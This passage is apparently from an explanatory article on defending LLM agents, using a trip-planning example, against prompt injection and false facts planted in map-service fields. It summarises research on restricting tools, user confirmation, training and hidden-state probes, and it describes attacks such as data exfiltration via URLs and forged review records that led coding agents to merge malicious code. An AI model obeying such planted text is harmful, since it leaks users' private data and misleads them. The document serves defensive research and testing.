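The rules are hard to write, partly because users sometimes want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe, and treats the resulting steps as authorised only within what the user delegated. False facts are equally hard to write rules for, because a rule that lets the agent plan around opening hours also lets in false ones, but the plan isn't useful without them.

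### Taking powers away and asking the user

Meta's guide lists three properties that are dangerous in combination: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. Meta advises that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these within a session. The trip planner has all three, since it reads strangers' text, sees a private calendar and can send email.

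One of Meta's examples, a travel assistant much like this one, keeps the first two properties and restricts the third by asking the user to confirm every reservation or deposit. It also visits only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it composed itself. This second restriction would block attacks like Lan and colleagues', which send private data out inside a web address.

The builder should also narrow the tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. The user's calendar login may allow the trip planner to delete every appointment, but the builder can limit the connector to a tool that adds appointments.

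A stricter design permanently removes the agent's risky tools as soon as it reads any untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that an agent protected this way leaks nothing that it wouldn't also leak if its model never obeyed untrusted text. For example, a hotel booking that the user requested may still reveal her dates to the hotel.

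The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, but a real attack may need several calls and adapt to the agent's replies. The proof also covers only leaks, so it offers no protection against a false closing time.

Under this design, the trip planner would read the calendar first and the map second, then show the user a plan without being able to send or book anything. The user could start a new session to make the bookings. The builder would have to carry over only checked values, such as a place's number and a time, because copying the whole plan would also copy the strangers' text.

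Each request for confirmation takes some of the user's attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways its rule can fail. The trip planner should therefore ask once per booking rather than for each of the 20 places it looks up.

Even an attentive user may approve the wrong thing if the agent has misread the facts. In one of Choi and colleagues' attacks, three coding agents asked for permission before merging malicious code, but their explanations relied on a forged code review record, so the merge looked safe. A confirmation screen for a booking would be more reliable if it took the payee, amount and date directly from the booking service instead of showing the agent's summary.

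### Training, and signals inside the model

Model developers can train models to give less weight to instructions in tool results. This seems to work well against familiar attacks. With no other defence, GPT-5.2 followed only about two of the 935 planted instructions in Choi and colleagues' tests. But its training hadn't taught it to separate a service's data from a stranger's, so text posing as trusted data still worked about half the time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

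Dong and colleagues looked for signs of an attack inside the model. As a model reads its context, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers took the hidden state *h* from just before the model begins its reply, and trained a simple probe to estimate the probability *p* that the latest tool result contains a planted instruction:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

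Researchers tested probes that look for signs of an attack in a model's internal activations. They used eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, with attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from the probes' training data. The probes scored a tool result containing an attack higher than one without an attack 93 to 98 percent of the time. These figures are slightly inflated because the team chose which layer of each model to report by its result on the same test. Even so, models that followed a planted instruction often had a clear internal sign of it.

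The defence tries to make use of that sign. When *p* exceeds 0.5, the agent program inserts a short warning about injection at the start of the model's own reasoning, and keeps doing so for the next three turns. The researchers tried this on the hardest attacks in their collection:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With a reminder on each tool result | With the probe | Ordinary tasks, no defence | With a reminder | With the probe |
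|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 68.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 93.5% | 91.8% |

The probe helped most on the weaker models. On the two largest models in the table, a plain reminder, which any builder can add, worked almost exactly as well.

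Only the provider of a closed model can read its hidden states, and Dong and colleagues tested no closed models. They found that a probe on Qwen3-8B could judge text from other models' sessions about as well as those models' own probes, so a builder might run a small open model alongside a closed one. The probe also still worked when software rewrote attacks until they fooled the agent, and when the planted text instructed the model not to encode any awareness of the attack. However, the researchers didn't optimise either kind of attack against the probe. The probe learned to recognise instructions, so it would probably miss a false closing time, which doesn't contain one.

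### Testing with a harmless marker

A builder can check the whole setup without writing a real attack. The first test shows which fields reach the model. The builder invents a place, puts a different nonsense word in each of its eight text fields, runs an ordinary request and searches the logged context for those words. If the word from the alt text appears, the connector isn't dropping alt text as intended. The invented place should be in a simulated tool result, because an entry on a public map would also reach other people's agents.

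The second test measures how often the agent obeys instructions in the fields. The builder puts an instruction like the heron sentence in each field in turn, using a different marker word for each, and counts how often the agent's answer ends in that word. The text should go through the real connector, since the same attack can fail in a chat window and succeed in a file. The builder also runs the agent without the instruction to check whether the word appears by chance.

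To test for false facts, the builder can plant an odd closing time, such as 15:07, and check whether it appears in the plan. To test for forged records, the builder can plant a name that imitates a top rating and check whether the agent reports that rating as the map service's own.

A clean result proves less than it seems to. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 60 independent trials is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

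*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So if 60 attacks in a row fail, the builder can rule out only success rates above about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To rule out rates above 1 percent, the builder needs 299 trials without a success for each field, or 2,392 for all eight. By the same formula, *APPA*'s 1,320 runs without a successful attack are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 percent.

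Sixty repeats of one request don't count as 60 independent trials, because the model may give nearly the same answer each time, so the builder should vary the request, the place and its position in the list. The limit also applies only to the sentence tested. A determined attacker would write something more persuasive, or have software rewrite each failed attempt, as Jin and colleagues did.

### The cost of dropping alt text

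Dropping alt text makes little difference to a user who can see the photos. A blind user planning the same trip may need the alt text to learn that the hotel entrance has four steps. A model that accepts images could describe the photo instead, but its description wouldn't include the fact that the photo shows the back door.

The user can receive alt text without the main model reading it. Jacob and colleagues allow for stored values that the user can read but the main model can't. The trip planner could pass each description straight from the map service to the user's screen reader and mark it as the uploader's words. A false description would still mislead her, but the agent wouldn't be presenting it as its own. A planted command would reach her instead of a model with tools.

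This doesn't work for agents that operate websites through the accessibility tree, where alt text may be the only name for a link to a hotel's page. The builder could keep alt text only for links and cut it to 80 characters, or have a reader model without tools sort each link into fixed categories such as "hotel page" and "advertisement". Both options would lose some detail, and neither has a published test.

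Removing alt text from a website would be a poor defense against planted text, because blind visitors would lose their image descriptions and attackers could use captions or titles instead.

### What platforms could do

A connector's developer often has to guess who wrote a field, but the service usually has a record. A map service could return, with each description, an identifier for the account that wrote it, the date of the last edit and whether anyone reviewed it. The identifier wouldn't need to reveal the contributor's name. jeybird248 points out that no standard exists for labelling content as safe or unsafe for agents. A service could provide these details even though it could hardly promise that a stranger's text is safe.

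Services could also return their own fields in one group and users' fields in another. The trip planner's connector could then drop or label the second group, and the same rule would cover any field the service later added to it. A model might still confuse the two groups, but the connector's ordinary code wouldn't. Meta suggests that tools could also declare which of Meta's three risky properties they involve, so that an agent program can determine in advance when an action needs approval.

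Screening is most efficient when the text is edited. If 1,000 agents each fetch a place description ten times, their filters have to check it 10,000 times, whereas the platform could check it once per edit. If the platform wrongly rejects an edit, the editor can also complain, but a user may never find out that their agent's filter wrongly dropped a place. Google already has Gemini check suggested place names before they go live.

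A check for planted instructions would have to let legitimate ones through, such as "Ring the bell twice" in the description of a guesthouse. Instead of rejecting every suspicious edit, a platform could send some to a human reviewer or return them with a warning. The model that screens edits should only be able to choose among these outcomes, because attackers will write instructions aimed at it too.

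False opening hours would pass this check because they contain no instruction. Google's emails to verified owners are more useful for catching false hours, because the owner knows when the shop is open.
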